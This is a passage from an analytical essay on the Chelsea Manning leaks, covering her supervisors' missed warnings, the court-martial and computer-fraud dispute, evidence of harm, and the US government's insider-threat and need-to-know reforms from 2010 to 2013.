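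This laxity made Manning's behaviour look ordinary. Some of her colleagues also ran programs from their desktops, and she had helped several of them set up a chat program that the unit relied on, so people were used to seeing her fiddle with computers. If nobody else in the room had added software or played music, someone might have asked about an unfamiliar program and a pile of discs.

### What the supervisors saw

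Well before Manning copied any files, her supervisors had serious warnings about her state of mind, but none of the warnings suggested that she would leak.

Jihrleah Showman, Manning's team leader at Fort Drum, testified by telephone in December 2011, and O'Brien published notes of the testimony. In about May 2009, after Manning missed a morning formation, Showman told Manning that she would have to report early for a couple of weeks. Manning screamed as loudly as she could and swung her arms. Manning later said that she felt people were listening to her and watching her every move. Showman told Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, who ran the section's enlisted soldiers, that Manning was a threat to herself and others. She also told him that Manning should not have access to classified material or deploy, but the Army sent Manning to Iraq.

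On 20 December 2009 Manning overturned a table during a meeting with another soldier, breaking a computer. Showman saw her look at a rifle and thought she was about to reach for it, but a colleague grabbed Manning and dragged her away. Manning kept her job in the secure room after this and after smaller incidents that Madaras described, such as slamming down a chair or staring at her screen without answering when people called her name.

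A soldier's leaders could file a report of derogatory information, and the Army could then suspend the soldier's clearance. Fulton thought somebody should have filed one after the December incident, and said a suspension could take effect immediately. The witnesses disagreed about whose job it was to file the report. Fulton named Adkins or a lieutenant. Showman said she had been acting security manager, but that the commander had to make the recommendation. She also felt that the section tried to keep its problems to itself, so the company's commanders did not learn of incidents they should have known about. Adkins had told her that he reported her concerns to somebody.

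By her own account, Manning began exporting the full set of war reports in late December and took them out of the room on 8 January. If the Army had responded to the December incident by suspending her clearance on 21 December, she would probably have taken none of the main collections. Each of the technical controls would have protected only part of the material. A cap on cables would have left the war reports exposed, and restricting the Afghan database would have left the Iraq reports and the cables exposed.

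The case for suspending Manning's access relies partly on hindsight, because many soldiers in a war zone lose their tempers, very few of them leak secrets, and nobody in the section had reason to think that she would. But a soldier who breaks equipment and seems to be reaching for a rifle is a poor choice for unsupervised access to secrets even if nobody expects her to leak them, and a suspension can be lifted if the worry turns out to be unfounded. Ferguson told the senators that supervisors had not had enough training to recognise such signs, and that some who did recognise them were afraid to act because a report might reflect badly on them.

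Manning's superiors did not act until May 2010. On the evening of May 7, Showman found Manning curled up on the floor of the conference room and warned an officer to be ready for something to happen. A few hours later, Manning punched Showman in the face. Fulton told Adkins to take away Manning's weapon and send her for a mental health assessment, and the unit moved her out of the secure room to a supply office.

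The unit had removed Manning because it no longer trusted her, and then placed her in the supply office. Staff Sergeant Peter Bigelow, who ran the office, said it also had a SIPRNet computer. No evidence shows that Manning used that computer to take more documents. But investigators found that someone had used the office's unclassified computer to extract thousands of military email addresses, in between visits to Manning's personal email account.

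Lieutenant General Robert Caslen, who led the Army's inquiry into the unit, sent Cherepko a letter of admonishment in March 2011 for failing to ensure that the brigade's network was properly certified. The Army also demoted Adkins by one rank. When prosecutors called Adkins to testify that December, he invoked his right to remain silent, so he gave no account at the hearing of what he had known and whom he had told. Kyle Balonek, a senior analyst in the section, also invoked his right to remain silent.

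### How it came to light

By early April 2010 WikiLeaks had published a diplomatic cable, an Army intelligence report and the helicopter video, so anyone responsible for SIPRNet could tell that files were leaking from the network.

The Army Counterintelligence Center looked for the source of the leak of its 2008 report on WikiLeaks, which Manning had sent to WikiLeaks along with the Guantanamo files. The centre's web developer, Peter Artale, had written software to count how many people read each report. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013), a draft transcript of one day of the trial, records his testimony. On 17 March, after the centre learned of the leak, his supervisor asked him who had viewed the report. His list included the network addresses of both of Manning's laptops. One had opened the report three times since 1 December, and the other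 had opened it late on 7 March, shortly before she sent it.

This was 11 days before she started copying the cables. The list was a weak clue, because it went back to 2008 and covered everyone who had opened the web page, most of them presumably for good reasons. Artale did not know whose addresses were on it. But Centaur had also recorded Manning's machine downloading 533 megabytes on 7 March from the server that held the Guantanamo files. An investigator who looked up what else each reader of the report had been doing that week would have had a good chance of noticing her. Artale emailed his results to his managers, but criminal investigators received the results only after they contacted the office.

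Manning nearly revealed her role in the leak. After WikiLeaks released the video in April, Fulton said that it could not be the same as the one on the unit's shared drive. Manning told Fulton that it was, then emailed her both versions to compare. Fulton testified that she still did not know whether they matched.

The Army learned of the copying because Manning described it to a stranger. In May 2010, after losing her job in the secure room, she sent encrypted emails to Adrian Lamo, a hacker in California who had been convicted of breaking into companies' computers. Lamo could not decrypt them and suggested an online chat. They talked from 20 to 26 May, and Manning described what she had taken and how. Lamo had told her that he was a journalist and a minister, and that she could treat the conversation as an interview or a confession. On 21 May, he contacted a former Army counterintelligence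 agent to ask how seriously he should take what she had said. He kept chatting with her for five more days, asking among other things how she had got the cables out.

Another acquaintance of Lamo's, Chet Uber, emailed the Army's computer crime unit, and on 25 May one of its agents spoke to Lamo. The Army arrested Manning two days later, four and a half months after she walked out with the first disc and more than six weeks after she uploaded the cables. When Shaver's unit asked for Centaur records, it already knew which two computers were hers and requested only their traffic.

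## The court-martial and the dispute over harm

Manning spent two years and nine months in custody before she entered a plea. By then she faced 22 charges. The most serious, aiding the enemy, can carry a life sentence.

On 28 February 2013, before reading her statement about the copying, Manning pleaded guilty to ten offences, most of them reduced versions of what prosecutors had charged. O'Brien's transcript shows the wording that her lawyer removed. Manning admitted willfully sending files to people with no right to them, but not that the files were "information relating to the national defense" or that she had reason to believe they could be used to injure the United States. The ten pleas carried up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors accepted the reduced plea on the Reykjavik cable and went to trial on most of the rest.

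Manning chose to have a judge, Colonel Denise Lind, decide the case alone. On 30 July 2013 Lind found her guilty of 20 of the 22 charges. *United States v. Manning* (Senior Judge Campanella, 2018), the Army appeal court's opinion, sets out the convictions and acquittals.

| Offence | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding the enemy | 1 | Acquitted |
| Causing intelligence to be published | 1 | Convicted |
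| Espionage Act | 8 | Convicted on 6, convicted of a reduced offence on 1, acquitted on 1 |
| Theft of government records | 5 | Convicted on all 5 |
| Computer fraud | 2 | Convicted on 1, convicted of a reduced offence on 1 |
| Breaking Army regulations | 5 | Convicted on all 5 |

To prove that Manning had aided the enemy, prosecutors had to show she knew the enemy could get the files through WikiLeaks. They presented evidence that Osama bin Laden had requested and received the Afghan war reports. A conviction would have treated sending documents to a publisher as supplying al-Qaeda. The other acquittal concerned a video of an airstrike in Afghanistan. Prosecutors dated that offence to between 1 November 2009 and 8 January 2010, so a conviction would have suggested that Manning began leaking soon after she reached Iraq.

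After the verdict, Manning faced up to 136 years, according to Army News Service's *Manning guilty of 20 specifications, but not 'aiding enemy'* (2013), though the appeal court later used a maximum of 90. On 21 August Lind sentenced her to 35 years and a dishonourable discharge. Lind gave no reasons at the brief hearing, as Dishneau and Jelinek (2013) reported in *Manning sentenced in WikiLeaks espionage case*. She took 1,293 days off the sentence for time already served, including 112 days to compensate for overly harsh conditions at a Marine jail in Quantico, Virginia. Officers there had kept Manning on suicide or injury watch against the advice of mental health staff.

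In January 2017 President Obama commuted the sentence to time served plus 120 days, and Manning left prison that May. The commutation did not affect her convictions or her discharge. In May 2018 the appeal court upheld all the convictions, but reduced one of those for theft to a lesser offence.

### The computer-fraud charge

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. The section that prosecutors used makes it a crime to obtain classified information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access, and then pass it to someone not entitled to receive it. The act defines exceeding authorised access as using legitimate access to get information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain". Manning could open any cable in Net-Centric Diplomacy, so prosecutors had to explain how she had exceeded her authorised access.

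Prosecutors first argued that Manning had exceeded her authorized access because she opened the cables to give them away, and the Army's acceptable use policy let soldiers use SIPRNet only for official business. On 8 June 2012 the judge, Denise Lind, rejected this theory. She ruled that the phrase "exceeds authorized access" covers restrictions on access to information, not on its use.

Prosecutors then argued that Manning had exceeded her access by collecting the cables with Wget, a program the Army had not approved for her computer. In their *Renewed Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense* (2012), her lawyers compared this to a soldier who installs Firefox on an Army computer where Internet Explorer is the only approved browser, then uses it to open a cable. They argued that the soldier would have broken the rule on software, which the Army could punish separately, but would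 still have had the same right to read the cable.

The lawyers also pointed out that the new theory could not cover the Reykjavik cable, which Manning had saved without Wget. Prosecutors later accepted her plea to a reduced offence for that cable, which carried at most two years instead of ten. Manning had been allowed to open both this cable and the ones she downloaded with Wget, and she sent them all to the same website. The main difference was the program she used.

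O'Brien's *Criminal Elements and Definitions for ‘exceed authorized access’ CFAA 18 USC 1030(a)(1)* says that prosecutors could not produce a signed use policy to support the software rule because the brigade no longer had any. Manning's lawyers could not easily show that other soldiers had broken the rule, because the Army had preserved only the computers she had used. It could identify 14 other computers from the secure room, but two no longer worked, seven had been completely wiped, and another had been partly wiped. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported her appeal, argued that commanders rarely enforced the rule, which also covered computer games.

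Lind convicted Manning anyway. She ruled after the trial that, for classified information, the phrase could include restrictions meant to keep the information secure and free of malicious software. She read the word "so" in the definition to mean "in a manner", which meant that someone could exceed their access by getting permitted information in a forbidden way. The appeal court agreed, reasoning that Wget had contacted the State Department's server directly and bypassed the portal that people normally clicked through. Campanella wrote that it "would present a different issue" if Manning had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 or more classified cables in the charge.

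The portal was not a barrier, because it had no password and the server sent the same cable to Wget as to a browser. Still, the appeal court had a point that a rule about how people collect information differs from a rule about why they want it. Hollander, Ward and colleagues (2018) noted in *Supplement to Petition for Grant of Review*, filed with the highest military court, that two federal appeal courts had already refused to read "so" as Lind did. The charge also mattered less than the long argument over it might suggest, because Campanella held that even if the act did not apply, Manning's guilty plea to the reduced offence would support a conviction under military law.

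In June 2021 the Supreme Court considered the same definition in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not broken the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by opening permitted information for a bad reason. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, comparing Van Buren to someone who trespasses by entering land for a purpose other than the one permitted.

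The government had argued that "so" covers any limit on the manner or circumstances of access. The majority thought this far too broad and read the word as referring only to getting information through a computer that the person is allowed to use. Lind and the appeal court had both relied on a reading much like the government's, so Manning's computer-fraud conviction would probably fail today.

Some doubt remains because the Court did not decide whether a written policy can put information off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited, told the ABA Journal in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a person must now get past "a gate that is down" to violate the law. A prosecutor could argue that Army policy was such a gate and closed the direct route to the server. But the policy banned unapproved programs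 and did not block any connection available to Manning.

An employee who is allowed to open a company's records and sells them to a competitor therefore does not break this act, though the Congressional Research Service notes that laws on trade secrets, fraud or espionage may still apply. Manning would still have faced charges of theft and of violating the Espionage Act.

The software rule let the Army punish Manning in 2013, but it didn't stop her in 2010 because the laptops ran whatever programs soldiers put on them. Manning knew the rules. She had signed two nondisclosure agreements, and in June 2008 she made a slide show that warned against posting sensitive information on the internet. Such rules presumably deter some people, and a 35-year sentence may deter more, but neither stops someone who accepts the risk or doesn't expect to be caught. A limit that the computer enforces can stop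 such a person, and since *Van Buren* it also makes prosecution easier. If the database had blocked Manning from most of the cables and she had bypassed the block, she would much more clearly have exceeded her access.

### Evidence of harm

Prosecutors did not have to prove that the leak had hurt anyone. For the Espionage Act charges, they needed to show that the files were closely held, that disclosure was potentially damaging, and that Manning had reason to believe the files could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

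Prosecutors also had to prove what the files were worth, because stealing records worth more than $1,000 carries up to ten years in prison and stealing less valuable ones carries up to one. Daniel Lewis, a counterintelligence adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated what foreign intelligence services would pay. He had never valued a classified document before preparing for the trial, and Hollander and colleagues objected that he looked at small samples and considered only successful sales. These criticisms of his method are fair, but some foreign service would very likely have paid $1,000 for a quarter of a million cables. The appeal court accepted his evidence except on the military email addresses, whose value it found too speculative. It also held that copying the files counted as theft even though the government kept the originals, because the government had lost exclusive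 use of the information.

Evidence of harm came mainly at the sentencing hearing, which began the day after the verdict. The first witness, retired Brigadier General Robert Carr, had led the Information Review Task Force, the Pentagon team that assessed the damage. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, had warned that WikiLeaks might already be responsible for the death of a soldier or an Afghan family. But Carr testified that he had never heard of anyone named in the Afghan reports being killed because of them, according to Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths*. The Taliban had claimed to have executed an informant they found in the reports, but his name was not in them.

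Democracy Now! reported that Carr had admitted "not a single person lost their lives". His quoted answer, "I don't have a specific example", was more limited. His team had tried to notify people named in the reports, but could not find some of them and learned that others had died before WikiLeaks published anything. Military officials credited these efforts with keeping people safe. The task force could have missed a death in a remote village, but it had a strong reason to look for one, and Courthouse News noted that journalists had not found one in three years either. Deaths on the scale officials had feared therefore seem unlikely, though the testimony can't rule out an isolated death.

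Carr described other damage. Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial* summarises his testimony that the leak had revealed tactics, strained relations with some allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating with American forces. His deputy, John Kirchhofer, described angry reactions from NATO allies, but would name the countries only in closed session. Prosecutors also said Carr would testify that the leak had made people trust junior analysts less.

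Patrick Kennedy of the State Department testified that foreign officials had become less willing to speak frankly to American diplomats. This is plausible, since people who talk to an embassy in confidence expect their words to stay private. The effect is very hard to measure, because there is no record of conversations that never happened. The State Department also had an interest in stressing the damage.

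Robert Gates, who was defense secretary when WikiLeaks began publishing the cables, had little reason to play down the harm. He called the more alarming descriptions of the cables' effect on American foreign policy "fairly significantly overwrought". His remark suggests that governments kept dealing with the United States because they needed to, even when they were embarrassed or angry. It does not show what happened to Afghans named in the war reports.

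### Manning's reasons

Manning told the court that she wanted the public to debate the wars and American foreign policy. Her writings from 2010, before her arrest, are mostly consistent with this. In her note to WikiLeaks, she described the war reports as "removing the fog of war". When Adrian Lamo asked why she had not sold the material to Russia or China, she replied that it belonged in the public domain. She also looked forward to "witnessing the world freak out", which fits less well with a wish for sober debate. There is no sign that she sought money or worked for a foreign government.

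Journalists, researchers and lawyers used the material. The helicopter video showed the killing of two Reuters employees, and Reuters had tried and failed to get the video from the military. Iraq Body Count, a group that records civilian deaths, estimated that the Iraq reports would add about 15,000 deaths to its count. Lawyers for Khaled el-Masri, a German whom the CIA had wrongly detained, submitted cables to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in 2012.

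Human Rights Watch (2013) thought the sentence was far heavier than those most democracies impose for leaks to the public, and contrasted it with the failure to punish senior officials for torture. According to the Courage Foundation's *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning’s appeal*, the American Civil Liberties Union argued on appeal that the Espionage Act is too broad if courts ignore the public's interest in what a person disclosed. The appeal court replied that Manning had no First Amendment right to disclose the files, and that her training had made the rules clear to her. Manning had conceded at her plea hearing that the decision to release the files was not hers to make.

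The argument that Manning was a whistleblower is strongest for the video, which she had watched and which showed a specific event she thought the public should judge. It is much weaker for the cables, because she could not have read them all before sending them. She assured WikiLeaks that the war reports did not identify sources, but they named Afghans who had dealt with American forces. Checking nearly half a million reports for names would have taken her years, and by sending them all, she left WikiLeaks to decide which names to remove.

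## The need-to-know reforms of 2010 to 2013

The Army arrested Manning in May 2010, and its investigators soon had chat logs in which she described copying a quarter of a million cables. The Pentagon nonetheless waited until 12 August, more than two weeks after WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports, to begin reviewing its security. Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the defense secretary then ordered two studies, one of the department's rules for protecting information and one of how units in the war zones handled classified files. The State Department left its cable database open to SIPRNet until the end of November, when newspapers were already printing the cables. In April 2011, *One Year After Collateral Murder Release*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, pointed out these delays and complained that some of the fixes would not be finished until 2013.

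### Disc burners

Manning carried the war reports, the helicopter video and the cables out of the secure room on discs, so the quickest fix was to stop SIPRNet computers from writing to discs. By March 2011 the Pentagon had done this on about 88 percent of the machines, mostly by using the Host Based Security System to disable removable media. Administrators install this package of security software on each computer and manage it centrally. On computers that did not yet have the package, technicians deleted the disc-burning software, removed the drive, or blocked external devices in the computer's settings.

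The remaining 12 percent of machines, most of them in war zones, could still write to discs because units had to move data to allies' networks and to weapons. Takai and Ferguson said these machines were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks where two people had to be present. The software also reported every write as it happened, and every attempt on a machine that did not allow writing.

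Manning's brigade shared intelligence with Iraqi forces, so it would probably have kept at least one working disc burner. To use it, she would have had to bring another soldier. That soldier might well have allowed the disc of war reports, since her colleagues had seen a labelled disc in the open and had not objected. A disc of American cables from all over the world would have been harder to explain. A second person helps only if they look at what is being copied, and people who do this several times a day tend to stop looking. Still, Manning would have had to involve a colleague at least three times between January and April, whereas in fact she could copy the files alone.

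The limit on discs works much better against large leaks than small ones. Printed at two pages each, the 251,287 cables would fill about 1,000 reams of paper, which nobody could carry out of a guarded room unnoticed. The Reykjavik cable would fill two sheets. Corin Stone, who was responsible for information sharing among the intelligence agencies, said that technology could also limit printing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks*.

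The Pentagon could have done most of this earlier. In 2008 someone introduced malicious software into its systems through removable media, and the department announced that it would stop using such media, according to emptywheel. But Thomas Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that only thumb drives had been turned off "for some time". Disc burners stayed on, probably because the department was worried about harmful programs coming in, which it had just learned thumb drives could carry, and gave less thought to files being copied out.

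### Monitoring

Manning's downloads ran for 13 days in March and April 2010 without anyone noticing. The Host Based Security System was not yet installed in the war zones. By the end of November, it covered 60 percent of SIPRNet, according to Scientific American, and the Defense Department planned to finish installing it in June 2011.

This software was mainly good at reporting on the computer itself, including what devices it had and when someone wrote to a disc. The Pentagon planned to add the Audit Extraction Module, developed by the National Security Agency, to find odd behaviour by users. Computers on the network already logged what their users did. The module would pick out events that suggested misuse and report them to the people running the network. The Pentagon planned to try it in the summer of 2011.

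Takai and Ferguson liked the module partly because it was cheap, since it plugged into software they had already installed. They conceded that commercial tools used by some intelligence agencies could do much more. But those tools were expensive to run even on small networks where all the computers were alike, and SIPRNet was large and had many kinds of computers. The Army was working on a trial of one such tool on parts of its intelligence networks.

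Amit Yoran, a former head of the government's computer emergency team, told Scientific American he was not convinced that the Host Based Security System would have prevented the leak or identified the person responsible. The details of the copying, which became public later, mostly support him. A record of disc writes would have shown administrators that an analyst in Iraq was burning discs, which analysts there did all the time. The audit module had a better chance, because a program that counted requests could hardly have missed Manning's downloads. But someone would first have had to set the module to monitor the number of requests.

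Limiting disc burning to a few kiosks also makes monitoring more useful. The list of writes becomes short enough for someone to check, whereas a list covering every laptop would be full of ordinary events and nobody would read it. An attempt to burn a disc on any other machine is suspicious in itself.

In February 2012 two Pentagon officials told senators that the department's cyber command was monitoring SIPRNet and had a way to report "certain anomalous behaviors". They said that knowing about the monitoring would itself deter "willful mischief". This is probably true of people tempted to look up a neighbour or take a few files to a new job, but it is less likely to be true of someone who has already decided to risk prison.

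Progress varied a lot between agencies. In written answers published by the Federation of American Scientists, Stone said that the FBI and the CIA could already track what their users opened and detect excessive downloads to varying degrees. She placed the National Security Agency (NSA) among several agencies whose capabilities were still "maturing", and said others lagged behind. The NSA, which wrote the Pentagon's audit tool, was therefore still working on its own defences a little over a year before Edward Snowden's disclosures.

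### Smart cards and roles

The logs from 2010 identified computers, not the people using them. Manning shared one of her two laptops with another analyst, so even a correct address would have left some doubt about who was using the laptop.

In response, the Pentagon set out to give each SIPRNet user a smart card. The card holds a secret cryptographic key and a certificate in which the department vouches for the owner's identity. When the user logs in, the system sends a challenge that only a card with that key can answer correctly, so a server can tell which person is asking for a document. The department planned to issue 500,000 cards by the end of 2012 and to have all SIPRNet web servers require them by the middle of 2013. Teresa Takai told the senators that production capacity limited the pace, as did the need to fit card readers to computers on ships and in remote places.

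Staff already used similar cards on the Pentagon's unclassified network. emptywheel was astonished that the department was only then bringing its classified network up to the same standard, and the delay is hard to excuse. The cards would not have stopped Manning, who was authorized to log in, but they would have linked each of her requests to her name, which would have helped anyone investigating in March 2010.

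The cards also made role-based access possible. Once a server has identified a user, it can look up their job and grant access accordingly. It might let any intelligence analyst at the command responsible for the Middle East open a document, even if the analyst had never visited the site and had no account there. This would have kept one of the main attractions of the Pentagon's 2003 data policy, which was meant to serve readers nobody had foreseen. It would also have ended the practice of opening a site to everyone because passwords were too much trouble.

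Writing the rules is the hard part. Takai and Ferguson admitted that roles are hard to define and that a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of data. Takai expected connecting roles to information to take longer than handing out the cards.

Roles also have to mean the same thing at every agency. Kshemendra Paul, who managed the government's information sharing environment for terrorism, told the senators that agencies used five different frameworks for managing identity. A computer can match one agency's label for a person with another agency's label for a document only if both labels follow a common scheme. Paul thought the frameworks were already fairly similar, but said his office had to keep them from diverging.

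A role-based access rule written for Manning's job should have shut her out of the Guantanamo files and most of the cables, but not the Iraq reports, which were more than half of the items she took. It might also have left the Afghan reports open, because the Army had at one point planned to send her brigade to Afghanistan. Senator Lieberman was therefore too optimistic when he presumed that role-based access would have kept her from seeing so much information, "if any at all".

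### Where the cables went

State responded by taking its cables off SIPRNet. A spokesman, Philip Crowley, said at the time that the department had "temporarily severed" the connection, Scientific American reported. The cables were still off the network in March 2011, when Patrick Kennedy told the Senate committee that State distributed them only through JWICS, the Top Secret network, and through the older system that sent cables automatically to 65 agencies.

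Moving the cable database from SIPRNet to JWICS was a sensible way to exclude hundreds of thousands of people who had never needed the cables. However, Manning could still have searched them, because she had a Top Secret clearance and could use JWICS from her workstation. The move would have protected the cables from an intelligence analyst like her only if JWICS had limited searching and copying better than SIPRNet did.

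Kennedy insisted that State was not holding anything back, since it was sending the same volume of cables to the same agencies as before. This was a fair description of what agencies received, but it overlooked soldiers with only a Secret clearance, who used to search the database directly and now depended on someone passing on the right cable. Few soldiers may have missed the database, since it was little known, but State had no obvious way to find out.

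State already distributed cables internally by job, so officers on the French and Japan desks received different sets. Kennedy acknowledged that this was harder for other agencies, with their much larger staffs. State also had an automated tool to detect anomalies on its classified network, and analysts who examined the results. For this reason emptywheel thought State deserved almost none of the blame. But a tool that monitors State's own staff is of little use when someone in the Army downloads the cables, and State had put them in a database that any SIPRNet user could open.

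### Asking first or checking afterwards

Senator Susan Collins wanted people's access to information to depend on their positions and the topics they were responsible for. They would need a supervisor's approval for anything else. Her proposal avoids Kennedy's objection that State cannot know what Private Smith works on, because the request would go to Smith's supervisor, who knows what Smith's work is.

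The Markle Task Force on National Security in the Information Age, a group of former officials and technology experts that had long campaigned for wider sharing, argued in written testimony to the committee that the government should not respond to the leak by sharing less counterterrorism information. It recommended audit logs that nobody can alter and an "authorized use" standard, which gives people access if they have a purpose connected with their mission. People could then follow an unexpected lead without first persuading a superior, but they would leave a permanent record of what they had opened.

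The practical difference between the two proposals depends on how often analysts need something outside their usual subject. Asking a supervisor once a month is little trouble, but if analysts have to ask ten times a day, supervisors will either slow the work down badly or approve everything without looking. Collins warned at the end of the hearing that officials could define roles so narrowly that they would bring back "the bad old days where no one shared anything".

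In Manning's unit, Captain Lim had sent the whole section a link to the cables and told its members to use them, so he might well have approved a general request. A request for a cable about Iceland, though, should have looked odd. No supervisor could have approved a quarter of a million requests one by one, so if Collins's rule required approval for particular documents rather than the whole database, it would have stopped the bulk download even under a very lenient supervisor.

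Audit logs are a weaker protection against that kind of download. At least two systems had logs of Manning's activity in 2010, but nobody examined them until she had confessed to a stranger. Making a log unalterable improves it as evidence, but someone still has to read it, and in this case they would have had to act quickly. Manning finished downloading on 9 April and sent the cables to WikiLeaks the next day. A careful monthly review would probably have identified her, but not in time to stop her from sending the cables.

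The better argument for Markle's approach is that it does little harm to a reader who opens a few dozen documents on an unfamiliar subject. The government could have allowed such reading and checked the records later, while requiring advance permission for anything much larger. Neither proposal made this distinction, but both are compatible with it.

### Executive Order 13587

President Obama signed the main reform on 7 October 2011, almost a year and a half after Manning's arrest. The White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) begins by calling for classified information to be shared immediately with authorised users around the world, and then for "sophisticated and vigilant means" to share it securely. It sets out agencies' responsibilities and creates several bodies to write the rules and check that agencies follow them, but contains almost no technical rules itself.

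The order requires the head of every agency that runs a classified network, or uses one run by another agency, to appoint a senior official to oversee both sharing and protection. The agency must also run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, assess its own compliance every year, and give outside assessors the information they need. In 2010 State had relied on the Pentagon to control who could read its material, and the Pentagon had relied on the owner of each site. The order made both departments answerable for safeguarding information, though it did not specify which of them should control who could read a shared database.

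Four bodies support the agencies:

| Body | Who leads it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | White House budget office and National Security Staff | Sets government-wide goals and reports to the president each year |
| Classified Information Sharing and Safeguarding Office | Part of the office that manages the information sharing environment | Provides full-time staff for the committee |
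| Executive agent | Secretary of Defense and director of the National Security Agency, jointly | Develops technical standards and assesses compliance |
| Insider Threat Task Force | Attorney general and Director of National Intelligence | Writes policy and minimum standards, and assesses agencies' programmes |

The arrangement made the department that had left disc burners on Manning's laptops responsible for technical standards. This made practical sense because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had most of the government's expertise in protecting classified networks. The order also provided for assessments by the task force, which the Pentagon did not lead, but the task force had no power to punish an agency that fell short. It could report to the steering committee, which could recommend corrections and refer disputes to senior officials at the National Security Council. All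 of these measures depended on funding from Congress.

*Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, published by the White House on the day of the signing, described agencies' progress. Agencies had limited the number of people who could use removable media, were "accelerating" work on identifying users, and were putting role-based access in place. Officials had begun planning to define a policy for auditing across different agencies' networks. The list runs roughly from the easiest repair to the hardest. An agency can switch off a disc drive by changing its settings, but to recognise suspicious behaviour it has to know what its staff normally do.

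### The minimum standards and contractors

The order gave the task force a year to issue minimum standards. Obama issued them about six weeks late, on 21 November 2012, as the *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (The White House, 2012). Agencies then had 180 days, until May 2013, to set up an insider threat programme.

The standards cover six subjects. An agency must appoint a senior official, bring together information that might reveal a threat, train the staff of its insider threat programme, and give them access to the records they need. It must also monitor what users do on classified networks and teach all cleared employees to recognise and report warning signs. The definition of an insider threat includes people who cause harm "unwittingly", so the programmes are meant to deal with carelessness as well as deliberate harm.

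The requirement to combine records addresses a failure in Manning's brigade. Her team leader knew about her outbursts and network sensors recorded her downloads, but no one person knew about both. Under the standards, a small central staff should receive reports from supervisors, security officers and personnel departments, and compare them with the person's network activity. This would have made it easier to spot an analyst who had frightened colleagues in December and was downloading thousands of cables a day in March.

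The 2012 policy covers contractors' employees when they use government networks, but rules for companies that held classified information on their own premises came later. DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice from the agency that oversees contractors' security, announced that requirements were coming. In May 2016 the Pentagon changed its security manual for contractors and gave companies about six months to set up insider-threat programmes. The change came three and a half years after the standards for government agencies, although contractors did much of the same work with the same secrets.

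### Profiling and whistleblowers

Agencies must give insider threat staff access to relevant records about their colleagues, including lie-detector results, travel, foreign contacts, financial disclosures, payroll, disciplinary files and requests to do outside work, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. The fear is that an agency will begin to treat people as suspects because of their debts, relatives abroad or unhappiness, even though they have not mishandled classified files.

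This worry is serious because leakers are so rare. Take the earlier example of 450,000 users, of whom four or five will leak. Suppose a profile catches every leaker and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a hundred. It would still flag about 4,500 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every leaker. These rates are invented, but any realistic profile would do worse. A limit on downloads should flag fewer innocent people, because almost no one has a reason to open 19,000 cables in a day. It is therefore better to start with what someone does on the network and turn to their personal records only if that activity needs explaining.

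The order also forbids the new bodies to seek to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WikiLeaks Prompts Stronger Safeguards for Classified Info* called this provision a gesture and said it was hard to see how systematic tracking could avoid having those effects, even unintentionally. This seems right, because an employee who gathers documents about wasted money for an inspector general looks much the same in a log as one who gathers them for a newspaper. Someone has to ask to find out which it is, and by then the employee's superiors may know who has been complaining.

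Officials responded with safeguards in the policy, which directs agencies to consult their lawyers and privacy officials, limit sensitive records to programme staff who need them, and tell employees how the rules protect them from unnecessary monitoring, including monitoring used to retaliate against whistleblowers. These useful rules apply a form of need-to-know to the staff who monitor employees. They don't help someone like Manning, because the whistleblower laws named in the order don't protect people who give classified files to a website.

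The safeguards would also have been more reassuring if employees could have read them from the start, but the government did not publish the policy when Obama issued it. According to beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*, the counterintelligence office released it only after an outsider had independently obtained a copy.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon missed the May 2013 deadline and did not issue its own insider threat policy until September 2014. GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) examined six parts of the department, including one military service and three agencies that support combat operations, and found that only two had met all six standards. The auditors also graded the department as a whole, so each standard has seven grades as of January 2015.

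| Standard | Fully met, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Appointing and supporting a senior official | 3 |
| Combining and analysing information | 3 |
| Training programme staff | 4 |
| Access to records | 5 |
| Monitoring users on classified networks | 2 |
| Training employees | 4 |

The sample was too small to represent the whole department, but it is telling that monitoring came last. All six organisations reported some technical means of monitoring, but two relied on a program that the Insider Threat Task Force did not regard as capable of full monitoring, and another was closely watching only a small trial group. Only three had worked out what normal activity looked like, and abnormal activity is hard to identify without that baseline. A Pentagon team had recommended establishing one in April 2000, ten years before Manning downloaded the cables.

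Controls on copying had gone much better. In February 2015 the Pentagon reported that it met all of the government's indicators for managing removable media, including alerts when someone tried to write to a disc or USB device. GAO did not verify this self-assessment, but military inspectors had checked 89 units between October 2013 and June 2014 and found that nearly all were following a 2013 order on protection against insiders.

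The department knew less about its remaining weaknesses. Congress had told it to keep analysing the gaps in its defences, but it suspended the survey it had started to do this, saying it lacked the money and staff. The office in charge of the insider threat programme told the auditors that it did not review the results of the inspections or of separate assessments by the National Security Agency. No office was responsible for running the programme day to day.

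In November 2017 the department's inspector general concluded that it had made progress but that "more progress is needed" (C4ISRNET, 2017). The Pentagon had created a programme office earlier that year. It issued its full implementation plan on 1 July 2019, according to GAO, more than six years after the deadline for having a programme. GAO accepted that the plan, the new office and later reporting to Congress together met its recommendations.

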